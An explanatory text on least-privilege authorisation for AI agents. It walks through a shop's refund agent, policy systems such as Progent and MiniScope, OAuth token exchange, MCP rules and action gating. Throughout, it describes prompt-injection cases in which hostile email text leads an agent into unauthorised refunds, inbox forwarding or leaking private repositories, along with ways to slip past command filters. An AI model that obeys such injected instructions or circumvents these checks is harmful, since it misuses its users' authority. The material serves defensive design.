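A permission should also end when the agent no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime. Suppose the agent makes one proper refund and keeps the refund permission after the ticket closes. It has done nothing wrong, but the next injected email it reads could exploit that permission. The shop could end the permission after a fixed time, after one use or when the ticket closes. The last option fits best here because a complaint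 may take ten minutes or three days to resolve.

### A policy for one ticket

Suppose the kettle complaint is ticket 881. A short policy for it could combine several of these limits.

```
POLICY for ticket 881
  ends when ticket 881 closes

  ALLOW read_order(order)
    IF customer_of(order) = customer_of(ticket 881)

  ALLOW issue_refund(order, amount)
    IF customer_of(order) = customer_of(ticket 881)
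    AND amount > 0
    AND amount + refunds_already_made(ticket 881) <= £100

  ALLOW send_email(recipient, text)
    IF recipient = email_of(customer_of(ticket 881))

  REFUSE everything else
```

The model proposes `issue_refund(4417, £38)`. The checking program confirms that the ticket is open and finds the rule for refunds. It looks up order 4417 in the shop's database and confirms that it belongs to the customer on the ticket. The shop has made no other refunds on this ticket, so the total would be £38. Every condition holds, so the program sends the call to the order service.

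The model then follows an instruction hidden in the customer's email and proposes `issue_refund(9021, £38)`. The ticket is still open and the total would be £76, under the limit, but order 9021 belongs to someone else, so the first condition fails. No other rule covers the call, so the program refuses it and tells the model why.

The result depends on where the program gets its facts. It must take the customer's identity from the shop's ticket system, because an attacker could write a false one into an email. It must also keep its own total of refunds, because a policy that limited only the size of each refund would let the agent issue ten refunds of £100.

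Even with this policy, the agent could refund £95 for a £38 kettle, because the policy doesn't compare the refund with the price. The shop could add that condition, but the policy still wouldn't check the text of the email.

### Where policies come from

The shop could write every policy by hand. This gives it exact control, but somebody has to anticipate each job and get each condition right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantees of systems that enforce such rules depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write them.

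Developers may also write a rule where nothing enforces it. Coding agents commonly read project instruction files, which can include security rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness.

A company can instead derive permissions from roles, as it often does for staff. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends giving agents managed identities and narrow roles, because a misconfigured permission can do more damage when one agent works across several systems. Roles are simple to administer, but like any fixed set of permissions that covers several jobs, they give the agent more permissions than each ticket requires.

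In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes using the role as an upper limit on an agent's permissions. Within that limit, a classifier selects permissions for the current task, and further rules forbid certain combinations. Noyan built a dataset of 600 synthetic workplace requests, each labelled with the minimum it needs from a list of 15 permissions. Developing the dataset and the company policy together reduced conflicts with role limits from 46 to 3, which suggests that trial requests can expose gaps in a written policy. This result does not test whether the classifier would choose well, and Noyan does not claim that it does.

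### Progent

A system can also derive the whole policy from the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft the rules and conventional code to enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, much like the rules for ticket 881. The code checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The policy changes as the agent learns what the job involves:

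1. The request reveals only that the agent must find the email. The drafting model allows one search, with the sender and subject the user gave.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The drafting model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the account and post to Slack.
3. The lookup returns the account name. The drafting model restricts Slack posts to that name.
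4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so the code blocks the call. The agent receives an error message and finishes the summary.

An attacker who can influence the drafting model could try to have it add a rule for sending email. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. Let $\text{Allowed}(\pi)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $\pi$ permits. A new policy $\pi'$ is a narrowing if

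$$\text{Allowed}(\pi') \subseteq \text{Allowed}(\pi),$$

and an expansion otherwise. A program called an SMT solver, which works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for a call that the new policy would permit and the old one would refuse. Replacing "may email the customer" with "may email the warehouse" counts as an expansion, although the number of rules stays the same.

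Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the set of allowed calls, but changes that expand it need approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. Between approvals, the set can only shrink, whatever the drafting model has read. In the example, the second step needs approval and the third does not.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks for prompt injection, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates.

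| Benchmark | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The researchers approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the approval requirement stopped nothing. This makes the low attack success rates more impressive in one respect, but they depended on GPT-4o leaving the attacker's calls out of the policies it drafted. Attacks aimed at the drafting step raised the AgentDojo rate only slightly.

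On AgentDojo, a policy drafted from the user's request and never updated reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every update that expanded it. Only 6% of updates did, so the reviewer had few to check.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Handwritten rules also stopped those attacks. For AgentDojo, the researchers had allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools in advance, so the result provides little evidence of how well a drafted policy limits reading. Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

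### MiniScope, PAuth and AgenTRIM

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the policy decision away from the language model. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. The user approves any scope the agent does not yet have, either once, for the session or permanently. Session permissions expire when the conversation ends.

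Finding the smallest set takes some calculation because several scopes may open the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the solver chooses scope $v$ and 0 if it does not, and let $c_v$ be the number of operations that scope opens. For each planned call $i$, let $V_i$ be the scopes that permit it. The solver minimises

$$\sum_v c_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in V_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i.$$

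Suppose a plan needs two calls. One narrow scope covers the first call and permits four operations, and another covers the second and permits five. A broad scope covers both calls but permits twelve operations. The solver chooses the two narrow scopes because they permit only nine operations in total. If the broad scope permitted only seven, the solver would choose it instead.

Counting operations does not account for how dangerous they are. It penalizes a scope with five ways to read a calendar more than a scope with one way to delete it. Zhu and colleagues note that developers can substitute another measure.

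They generated synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, and asked language models to choose the scopes. Three proprietary models matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open-weight models in 20–34%. The proprietary models usually chose enough scopes to do the job, but often chose more than the job needed. The solver's answers were the standard, so the comparison could not show a model outperforming the solver.

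Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when its tools needed 32. The extra access covered changing and deleting email, although the product offered only reading. These findings date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

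MiniScope made the agent 1–6% slower, not counting the time users spent on approvals. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted for approval on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Once the user grants a scope, MiniScope does not check the arguments of calls within it, so a refund scope granted for the kettle would also permit the refund on order 9021.

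PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose in place of OAuth scopes, authorises a specific call with specific values, and the permission ends with the task. Every service involved receives the user's task and uses a language model to work out what call it should expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase expects a transfer to Citi for the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but asks the user if the agent requests $101 or a different recipient.

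The researchers tested PAuth with 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which changed values, substituted tools or skipped a condition the user had set. PAuth accepted all the tasks and blocked all the adversarial calls. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls, which a user would otherwise have had to check one by one.

These perfect scores depend on Sharma and colleagues' strong assumptions that the task is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully and that each service's model translates it correctly. The clerk's request to refund the kettle leaves unclear whether to include the postage, so a service could misinterpret it and enforce the wrong amount. Each service would also have to run the checking software and a language model.

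The designs would treat the same three refunds differently. In the table's example, MiniScope's user has granted a refund scope, Progent has a rule allowing refunds of up to £100 on order 4417, and PAuth's user asked for a £38 refund on that order.

| Proposed refund | MiniScope | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| £38 on order 4417 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| £95 on order 4417 | Allows | Allows | Asks the user |
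| £38 on order 9021 | Allows | Refuses | Asks the user |

Progent would also refuse the £95 refund if its drafting model had written £38 into the rule. AgenTRIM, which Surapani and colleagues include in their review, adjusts which tools the agent can use at each step of a task. The shop could use such a filter to withhold the refund tool while the agent is reading the complaint.

### Shells, browsers and sandboxes

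All of these systems need to recognise what a call will do, which is difficult when the call goes to a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding-agent harness with four tools. The tools for reading, writing and editing files each take a file path, which the harness can compare with a list of permitted folders, but the shell tool takes an entire command as one piece of text.

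The harness can recognise some simple commands, but `python3 tidy.py` runs whatever code is in `tidy.py`, which the agent may have just written. A ban on `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't block `find . -delete`, which deletes them with a search command. The shell can also replace missing tools. For example, an agent without an email tool can still send email if its shell can reach a mail server.

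Browser clicks also contain nothing that a rule about refunds could match. Progent's rules do not cover clicks, but Shi and colleagues suggest that future policies could restrict them to part of the screen.

A sandbox avoids the need to interpret commands. It is a restricted environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what any program can reach. The limits apply to whatever the agent runs, including programs it has just written. They cover three kinds of access:

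- **Files.** The program sees only the folders that the designer has chosen, and it may be able to read some of them without changing them.
- **Network.** The program has no connection, or can reach only the addresses on a list.
- **Processes.** The program runs without administrator rights and cannot interfere with programs outside the sandbox. Any program it starts has the same limits, and the designer can cap the memory and time it uses.

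Suppose a customer sends the shop a damaged spreadsheet and the agent writes a script to repair it. The shop can run the script in a sandbox that contains a copy of the file and has no network connection. If the script runs `find . -delete`, the shop loses only the copy and can start again.

A sandbox's network limit restricts which addresses a program can connect to, but it does not distinguish between operations at those addresses. If the program can connect to the order service with the shop's token, the limit cannot allow a refund on order 4417 and block one on order 9021. The shop should keep that token outside the sandbox and make refunds available only through a tool whose arguments it can check. A program can also send data out through a permitted address, for example by uploading private files to a website it is allowed to visit.

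### The specification problem

Someone still has to decide what permissions a task needs, often before the agent has found out what the task involves. The harness in *Authority Is Not a String* sets an upper limit on the agent's authority before the agent reads any project files. This prevents hostile text in those files from influencing the limit, but it also prevents useful information in them from doing so.

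A limit that is too narrow stops legitimate work. Suppose the customer's husband bought the kettle from his own account. The policy for ticket 881 would block the refund because the order belongs to a different customer. The shop could remove that condition, but then the agent could also refund order 9021.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives a similar example from GitHub. One common kind of access token lets a coding agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. But that limited token would be useless for the user's next task, fixing a failing build.

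There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where either of two sets would be enough and neither contains the other. For instance, the support agent could find a customer's email address by reading her order or her account profile. The order reveals what she bought, and the profile might reveal her date of birth. Which is narrower depends on which disclosure matters more. MiniScope's solver chooses between such sets using its cost measure, and Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether only one set minimizes it. Yang and colleagues discarded scenarios from their test of over-privileged choices when reviewers found the difference in privilege ambiguous, so their rates describe only the clearer cases.

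The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. This reduces the harm from a poor initial choice of scopes, but it gives users more requests to judge. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that users are likely to approve broad increases in scope to get the work done.

That paper proposes elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of authority. Its owner sets an outer boundary, called the envelope, and the agent can request more authority within it. Each increase is a lease that expires, though the agent can give it up early. Increases draw on a budget that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

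More powerful operations carry a higher penalty. One suggested scale gives read access a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The penalty also rises with repeated requests and as the agent gets closer to a combination of permissions that the organisation forbids. The model receives these penalties while it plans, so it can use them to compare routes. If the agent keeps needing the same extra access for legitimate work, the system prompts the owner to decide whether to add it to the baseline.

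For the shop, the baseline might be reading orders, with refunds available on a short lease. A wrong first guess would then matter less, because the agent could obtain the refund permission temporarily. But a budget large enough for a proper refund can't prevent an improper one of the same size. Models also have no natural reason to save their budget, as the paper acknowledges, so a separate program has to enforce it. The paper offers a design and a worked example but doesn't establish how well the idea works in practice.

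Risk-aware tool exposure addresses the same problem through timing. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, keep a risky tool hidden until the task requires it and someone has authorised its use. Each tool has a label for its risk, a list $R$ of facts it needs in order to work, and a list $\alpha$ of facts that show authorisation. If $s$ is the set of facts established so far, the system can show a risky tool only when

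$$R \subseteq s \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha \subseteq s.$$

For a refund, $R$ might contain the order details and $\alpha$ the clerk's confirmation of the order number. The agent could read the complaint and look up the order, but it would not see the refund tool until the clerk confirmed the number.

To favor safer routes, the system also adds a risk penalty to the number of tool calls in each route and chooses the route with the lowest total. Low-risk tools add no penalty, medium-risk tools add $\lambda$ and high-risk tools add $4\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting that defaults to 2. Suppose the agent could finish a job with two calls, one low-risk and one high-risk, or with four low-risk calls. The short route scores $2 + 4\lambda$ and the long one scores 4. With $\lambda = 0$, the system takes the short route. At the default, the short route scores 10, so the system takes the long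 one.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on RiskGate, a benchmark they built. The method never exposed a high-risk tool without authorisation, and none of the injected instructions triggered the high-risk tools they targeted. Agents still completed the tasks that required those tools. Seven commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 4, showed the same pattern.

The result depends on attackers being unable to forge the authorisation. When the researchers let injected text supply the confirming facts, the defence collapsed. The shop would therefore have to record the clerk's confirmation from a button she presses, never from the wording of an email. The method also doesn't stop the agent from refunding the wrong amount once the refund tool is visible. Someone must also label every tool's risks and requirements correctly, so part of the specification problem moves from the individual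 task to the labels.

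## Whose credentials the agent acts with

The policy for ticket 881 limits which orders the agent can refund but not who can request the refund, so a trainee and a manager would get the same result. The order service can treat them differently only if the credential that the harness attaches to the call identifies whose authority the agent is using.

Product designers have three main choices. The agent can use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. It can use the credentials of whoever is talking to it. Or it can have its own identity and be permitted to do only what both the user and the company allow.

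### One question about a salary

Suppose the shop turns the support agent into a general assistant for its staff and connects it to the payroll service. The shop's service account can read every salary but cannot change any. A junior clerk, who can normally see only her own payslip, asks the assistant what the deputy manager earns.

If the assistant uses the service account, the harness sends the request with the shop's token. Because this account may read salaries, the payroll service returns the figure, and the assistant gives it to the clerk. She got it without hostile text or technical skill. The assistant has acted as a confused deputy, using the shop's authority for someone who doesn't have it.

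Ordinary business software often runs on a service account too. It avoids this problem because developers write code that controls which records each user sees. The shop could have its harness check the clerk's role before every call, but the harness would then need its own copy of the payroll service's rules, which someone would have to update whenever the originals changed.

If the assistant uses the clerk's credentials, the payroll service blocks it from changing salaries, just as it would block her. But when the payroll manager uses the assistant, it can change salaries because she can, even if she has only asked a question. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents should not automatically receive everything their users can access. They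 may do a task in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions.

The shop can instead give the assistant its own account, with permission to read salaries, and send the payroll service a credential that identifies both the assistant and the person it is working for. The service then allows only the operations that both may perform:

$$P = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}.$$

| | Service account | User's credentials | Agent's own identity |
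|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks for the deputy manager's salary | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| The payroll manager asks for it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The assistant tries to change a salary while working for the payroll manager | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Name in the payroll log | The service account | The user | The assistant and the user |

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, also limits the agent's permissions by task. Someone writes a template listing the permissions a type of task needs, and the agent receives only those that the user and the agent's service both hold. With a template for holiday requests, the assistant could not read salaries, even when acting for the payroll manager.

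Some jobs, such as an overnight stock report, have no user, so only the agent's own permissions and the task can limit them. Microsoft recommends managed identities for agents and wants each one to have a stated purpose and a named owner. The identity can stay the same as long as the agent is in service, while any extra permissions expire when a job ends.

### What an OAuth scope covers

Each OAuth scope is a short label, such as `orders.write`. When a user approves it, a program called the authorisation server issues an access token carrying that label. The service checks for the label each time the agent makes a call. If a shop's developers made `orders.write` cover refunds, cancellations and address changes, an agent that needs to make one refund can also cancel orders and change addresses.

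Developers have reason to group operations this way, because users have to read the list of scopes before approving it and usually approve it before anyone knows which orders will come up.

If a program requests one token with several scopes for several services, it is requesting every scope at every service. Suppose the support agent needs to write to the order service and read the mailbox. A single token with `read` and `write` for both would also let it read from the order service and write to the mailbox. Two separate tokens would give it only the access it needs.

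### Exchanging one token for another

The shop still needs a way to put both the clerk and the agent into one credential. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard method, which engineers also know by its number, RFC 8693. For the kettle refund, it could work as follows:

1. The clerk signs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies her. The token can include a field called `may_act`, which lists the support agent as a party that may act for her.
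2. The harness obtains a second token that identifies the agent.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorisation server, with the clerk's as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`. It adds the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid. It then applies its own policy to decide whether this agent may act for this clerk, and with which permissions.
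5. The server issues a new token.
6. The harness attaches the new token to the refund call, and the order service checks it before paying.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The shop's authorisation server | Identifies the issuer |
| `aud` | The order service | Identifies the service that should accept the token |
| `sub` | Clerk 17 | Identifies the person the agent is acting for |
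| `act` | The support agent | Identifies the party making the call |
| `scope` | Read orders, issue refunds | Limits the operations |
| `exp` | One minute after issue | Ends the permission |

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps an identity separate from the clerk's. The alternative is impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the clerk, so the order service cannot detect that an agent is calling. A harness that sends the clerk's token without an `actor_token` requests impersonation. Impersonation resembles using the clerk's own credentials, although the authorisation server can still issue a token with fewer permissions or a shorter lifetime.

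The standard allows the authorisation server to narrow the permissions during an exchange but doesn't require it to, so a server could name the agent correctly in `act` and still give it all of the clerk's permissions. The exchange also leaves the clerk's original token valid, and cancelling that token later doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. Giving the new token a short lifetime limits the damage from both problems. The standard's example uses a token that lasts one minute.

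Companies may also represent the agent in different ways. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent an agent across token types. His draft separates the registered software, the person who gave authority and the party now using that authority. In the shop, these would be the staff application, the clerk and the support agent. The draft is one engineer's proposal and not yet a standard.

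### Permission for one exact transaction

The new token still allows the agent to refund any order that the clerk can refund. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a standard that closes this gap, also known as RFC 9396. It lets a program describe the transaction itself in a field called `authorization_details`. Their example is a payment of 123.50 euros to Merchant A, including the merchant's account number. The shop could define a similar format for refunds:

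```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "order": "4417",
  "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "38.00" }
}
```

The authorisation server shows these details to the clerk. If she approves, it issues a token tied to them, and the order service rejects that token for order 9021 or for a £95 refund on order 4417. The authorisation server must reject requests that contain unknown fields or lack required ones, so if the shop has made the amount compulsory, the harness can't get a broader token by leaving it out.

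In PAuth, each service works out which call to expect, while under RFC 9396 the harness proposes the call and the clerk judges it. If an injected email causes the model to request a refund on order 9021, the clerk has to notice that the order number is wrong.

The details can still be broader than they look. In one of the standard's examples, a request lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos`. The program receives all four combinations, including permission to change contacts. To read contacts and change only photos, it has to send two separate objects.

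A program can later ask for a token that covers only part of what the user approved. The authorisation server then has to check whether the new request stays within that approval. Progent could compare any two of its policies because they used the same rule language. RFC 9396, however, has no standard method of comparison because each service decides what its fields mean. For example, `write` may include `read` at one service but not at another.

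Each service also has to publish its formats. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard gives programs no way to discover them, so the two sides have to agree on them in advance. That is manageable for a shop connecting to its own order service, but harder for an agent connecting to tool servers it has never used before. Zehavi's draft proposes a way for programs to look up the formats.

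### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current specification for connecting agents to tool servers, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional. Its OAuth rules cover servers that agents reach over the web. A tool server that runs on the same machine as the agent and exchanges text with it directly should instead take its credentials from its environment. Those credentials might belong to the user or to a service account, and the specification doesn't state which.

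Where a web-based server does use authorisation, the agent's software, called the client, first calls the server without a token. The server refuses the call and points the client to an authorisation server, ideally with a list of the required scopes. The client then requests a token and must name the tool server it plans to use the token with. Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that if the token worked anywhere, a malicious tool server could take the token it received and use it at another server that trusted the same issuer.

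The tool server must therefore reject tokens issued for other services. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), it also must not forward the client's token to any service behind it. It needs a separate token to call such a service.

| Topic | Rule for web-based servers that use authorisation |
|---|---|
| Naming the server the token is for | Required of the client |
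| Rejecting tokens issued for other servers | Required of the tool server |
| Forwarding the client's token | Forbidden |
| Requesting only the scopes needed | Recommended |
| Issuing short-lived tokens | Recommended |
| Rules for individual tools or arguments | Outside the authorisation rules |

Silverlock points out the omission in the last row. A shop that follows every rule in the table must still write its own check on the order number and the amount.

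*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July 2026 revision as mainly a clarification of established practice. Clients must now check which authorisation server sent a response whenever the response includes that information. When a server refuses a call partway through a task because the token lacks a scope, the client should now request the missing scope together with those it requested before. A client that read orders, then issued a refund and then cancelled an order would end up with all three scopes in its token. This prevents the client from losing permissions it still needs, but also leaves it with permissions it no longer needs.

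MCP bans forwarding tokens, but tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from May, observes that the protocol doesn't explain how a tool server should call other services on a user's behalf. The July revision still requires only that the server use a separate token. A payroll tool server could comply by obtaining that token for a service account that reads every salary. The clerk could then again learn what the deputy manager earns, unless the tool server checked the clerk's rights itself. Under the specification, servers are to take all necessary steps to keep data from unauthorised parties, but their developers decide what those steps are.

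### How AWS divides the limits

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives one answer for products built on its services. It puts different limits on different identities, which the agent uses together. (The agent also has its own entry in the company's directory.)

| Identity | What it represents | Limits it should carry |
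|---|---|---|
| Service | The role the agent's program runs under | The most the agent could ever do |
| Transaction | Temporary credentials for one call | The operations this task needs |
| User | The person who made the request | What that person may see or change |

For the salary question, the service identity could have permission to read payroll records, and the transaction credentials could limit the agent to the deputy manager's record. The call would also include the clerk's identity, and the payroll service would reject the call because she has no right to that record.

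This last check matters because AWS's gateway, which connects agents to tools, uses a single role that needs enough access for all the services behind it. If the payroll service checked only that role and not the clerk's identity, she would get the salary.

AWS recommends that temporary credentials last between 15 and 60 minutes. If the agent finishes its work in one minute, a 15-minute credential remains usable for another 14. AWS also recommends setting a permanent ceiling on the service role's permissions, so that a later change to the agent's policies can't raise them above it.

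### Handing work to a sub-agent

The rule that authority should only shrink as agents delegate applies at every hand-off. Let $P_0$ be the main agent's permissions for the clerk's task. If $T_k$ is the set of operations that the work passed on at hand-off $k$ requires, the sub-agent should receive

$$P_k = P_{k-1} \cap T_k.$$

Suppose the kettle complaint is forty messages long. The main agent starts a sub-agent to summarise them, and that sub-agent starts another to examine a photograph of the crack.

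| Agent | Permissions if each hand-off narrows them | Permissions if each hand-off copies them |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Read the thread; read order 4417; refund up to £38 on it; email the customer | The same four |
| Summarising sub-agent | Read the thread | All four |
| Photograph sub-agent | Open one attachment | All four |

If someone hides instructions in the photograph, a sub-agent with a copy of the main agent's permissions could issue the refund or email the customer before the clerk sees a summary. A sub-agent that can only open the attachment could do neither, but it could still describe the damage falsely and the main agent might issue a refund as a result. Narrowing therefore limits what a sub-agent can do directly (its permissions) more reliably than what it can cause, including through other agents (its authority).

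A limit can also be lost when one agent delegates work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Checking that the main agent didn't share its own credentials isn't enough, because the finance sub-agent might legitimately hold permission to make payments for other tasks. Each delegated request has to include the limits of the user's task, and those limits have to restrict whatever permissions the sub-agent already has.

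Token exchange can record each hand-off by nesting one `act` field inside another. The token for the photograph sub-agent would include:

```
"sub": "clerk-17",
"act": {
  "sub": "photograph-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

Under Jones and colleagues' standard, a service deciding whether to allow a call must consider only the current agent and the token's main fields, such as its scope and the user, and ignore the earlier agents in this chain. The chain helps an investigator afterwards, but the authorisation server has to narrow an agent's permissions, if they are to be narrowed, when it issues each token.

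Macaroons, another kind of token, let the holder add restrictions before passing the token on. The main agent could add a time limit, a maximum number of uses or a permitted recipient. Surapani and colleagues point out that these restrictions work only if the service receiving the token can interpret them. They also describe newer designs in which each agent adds a signed record of what it passed on. They consider these designs early proposals that depend on tool servers adopting common formats.

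Microsoft recommends that every service check the role and scope again on each call, even if the main agent has already done so. Otherwise, a service that relies on the agent's check could allow an unauthorized call that the agent missed.

### Tracing an action to a person

When an agent uses a service account to read a salary, the payroll log may show only that account. Scott raises this problem especially for sub-agents, because the employee who made the original request may not know which systems the sub-agents used. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a responsible person across all their systems, though they are cautious about whether it is representative.

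Microsoft and Silverlock each list what a useful record should contain. Applied to the kettle refund, their lists would produce something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Ticket 881 |
| Person | Clerk 17 |
| Acting agent | Support agent, with no sub-agent |
| Operation and object | Create a refund of £38 on order 4417 |
| Permission used | Refunds up to £38 on order 4417 |
| Decision | Allowed by the harness |
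| Result | Paid at 14:06 |
| Reference | 7F3A |

The order service and the payment system must also log the reference number, or nobody can match the entries reliably. If the main agent had used a sub-agent, the record would need an entry for each hand-off, with the same reference number.

The harness and the services should write these records themselves. A model's account of its work is weak evidence, as Silverlock argues, because text that changed its actions could also change what it reports. Microsoft considers a log of only the model's replies useless for an investigation. The records also need to distinguish reading data from changing it, since an agent that has read ten thousand orders poses a different risk from one that has altered them. They don't need to include every prompt and reply, and including them all would fill the log with customers' private details.

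### Valid credentials for an unwanted action

Suppose the shop has followed all this advice except for transaction-specific approval. The model still follows the injected instruction to refund order 9021. The clerk and the agent both have the right to refund that order. The token identifies both of them, has not expired and covers refunds. The order service therefore issues the refund, and the log correctly records that the agent was acting for clerk 17, even though the clerk never asked for the refund.

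An investigator could now trace the payment to a person but blame the wrong one. To avoid this, the record would also need to show that the order number came from the customer's email, not the clerk's request. Surapani and colleagues call such information provenance and want the system to consider it before allowing the call.

A token also records an earlier decision. Dissanayaka notes that the user may approve access once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured. She adds that OAuth does not establish whether the agent had good reason to request more access.

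Better protection against theft doesn't solve this either. Silverlock recommends tying each token to a secret key held by the harness, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it. With DPoP, the standard method for this, the harness signs the request's type and address, but not the order number or the amount. The harness therefore has to check the complete refund request and send it unchanged.

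These methods are also easier to apply when an agent works for one person. Silverlock treats access for several people at once as a harder problem. Suppose the payroll manager asks about a salary in a staff chat that the junior clerk can also read. The request comes from someone allowed to know the answer, so the payroll service returns the figure. The assistant then posts it in the chat, where the clerk reads it.

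## Choosing which actions must be checked before they run

A refund on order 9021 can have a valid token, fall within the agent's permissions and still be a mistake. An action gate could catch it before the money leaves the shop's account. But gating every call would slow the agent down, and the clerk gains little from approving each order lookup, so the shop has to decide which calls to gate.

### What makes an action consequential

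An action is consequential if getting it wrong could cause a loss large enough to justify a check. To judge this, a designer can consider whether anyone can undo the action, how much it affects, whether it reaches people or systems outside the company, and how sensitive the data is.

| Operation | Can the shop undo it? | How much does it affect? | Does it reach outside? | How sensitive is the data? |
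|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 4417 | Nothing to undo | One record | No | A name and address |
| Refund £38 | Only if the customer or bank cooperates | £38 | Yes | Low |
| Email the customer | No | One person | Yes | Depends on the text |
| Replace the tax table | Yes, if someone saved the old one | Every sale until someone notices | Yes, through prices | None |

A single risky property can be enough to require a check before an action runs. Edits to the tax table, for example, need a check because an error would misprice every sale, even though the table is easy to restore and contains nothing private.

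Reversibility has received the most detailed treatment. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agent actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changed | Act | Read an order |
| R1 | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private note |
| R2 | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Cancel a supply order for a £5 fee |
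| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Change who can open the mailbox |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit authorisation | Email a customer |

Used alone, this scale would stop the agent before every routine apology. A gate that refuses such actions outright does worse. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one that looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed call. Each undo step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1. Exact reversals score highest, partial compensation scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence $\pi$:

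$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

The gate refuses any call that scores below 0.80. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, but five of the six got worse in retail, where gpt-oss-120B's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A likely reason is that retail customers often ask for actions that are hard to reverse. Task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, but it still seems better to check hard-to-reverse actions than to forbid them.

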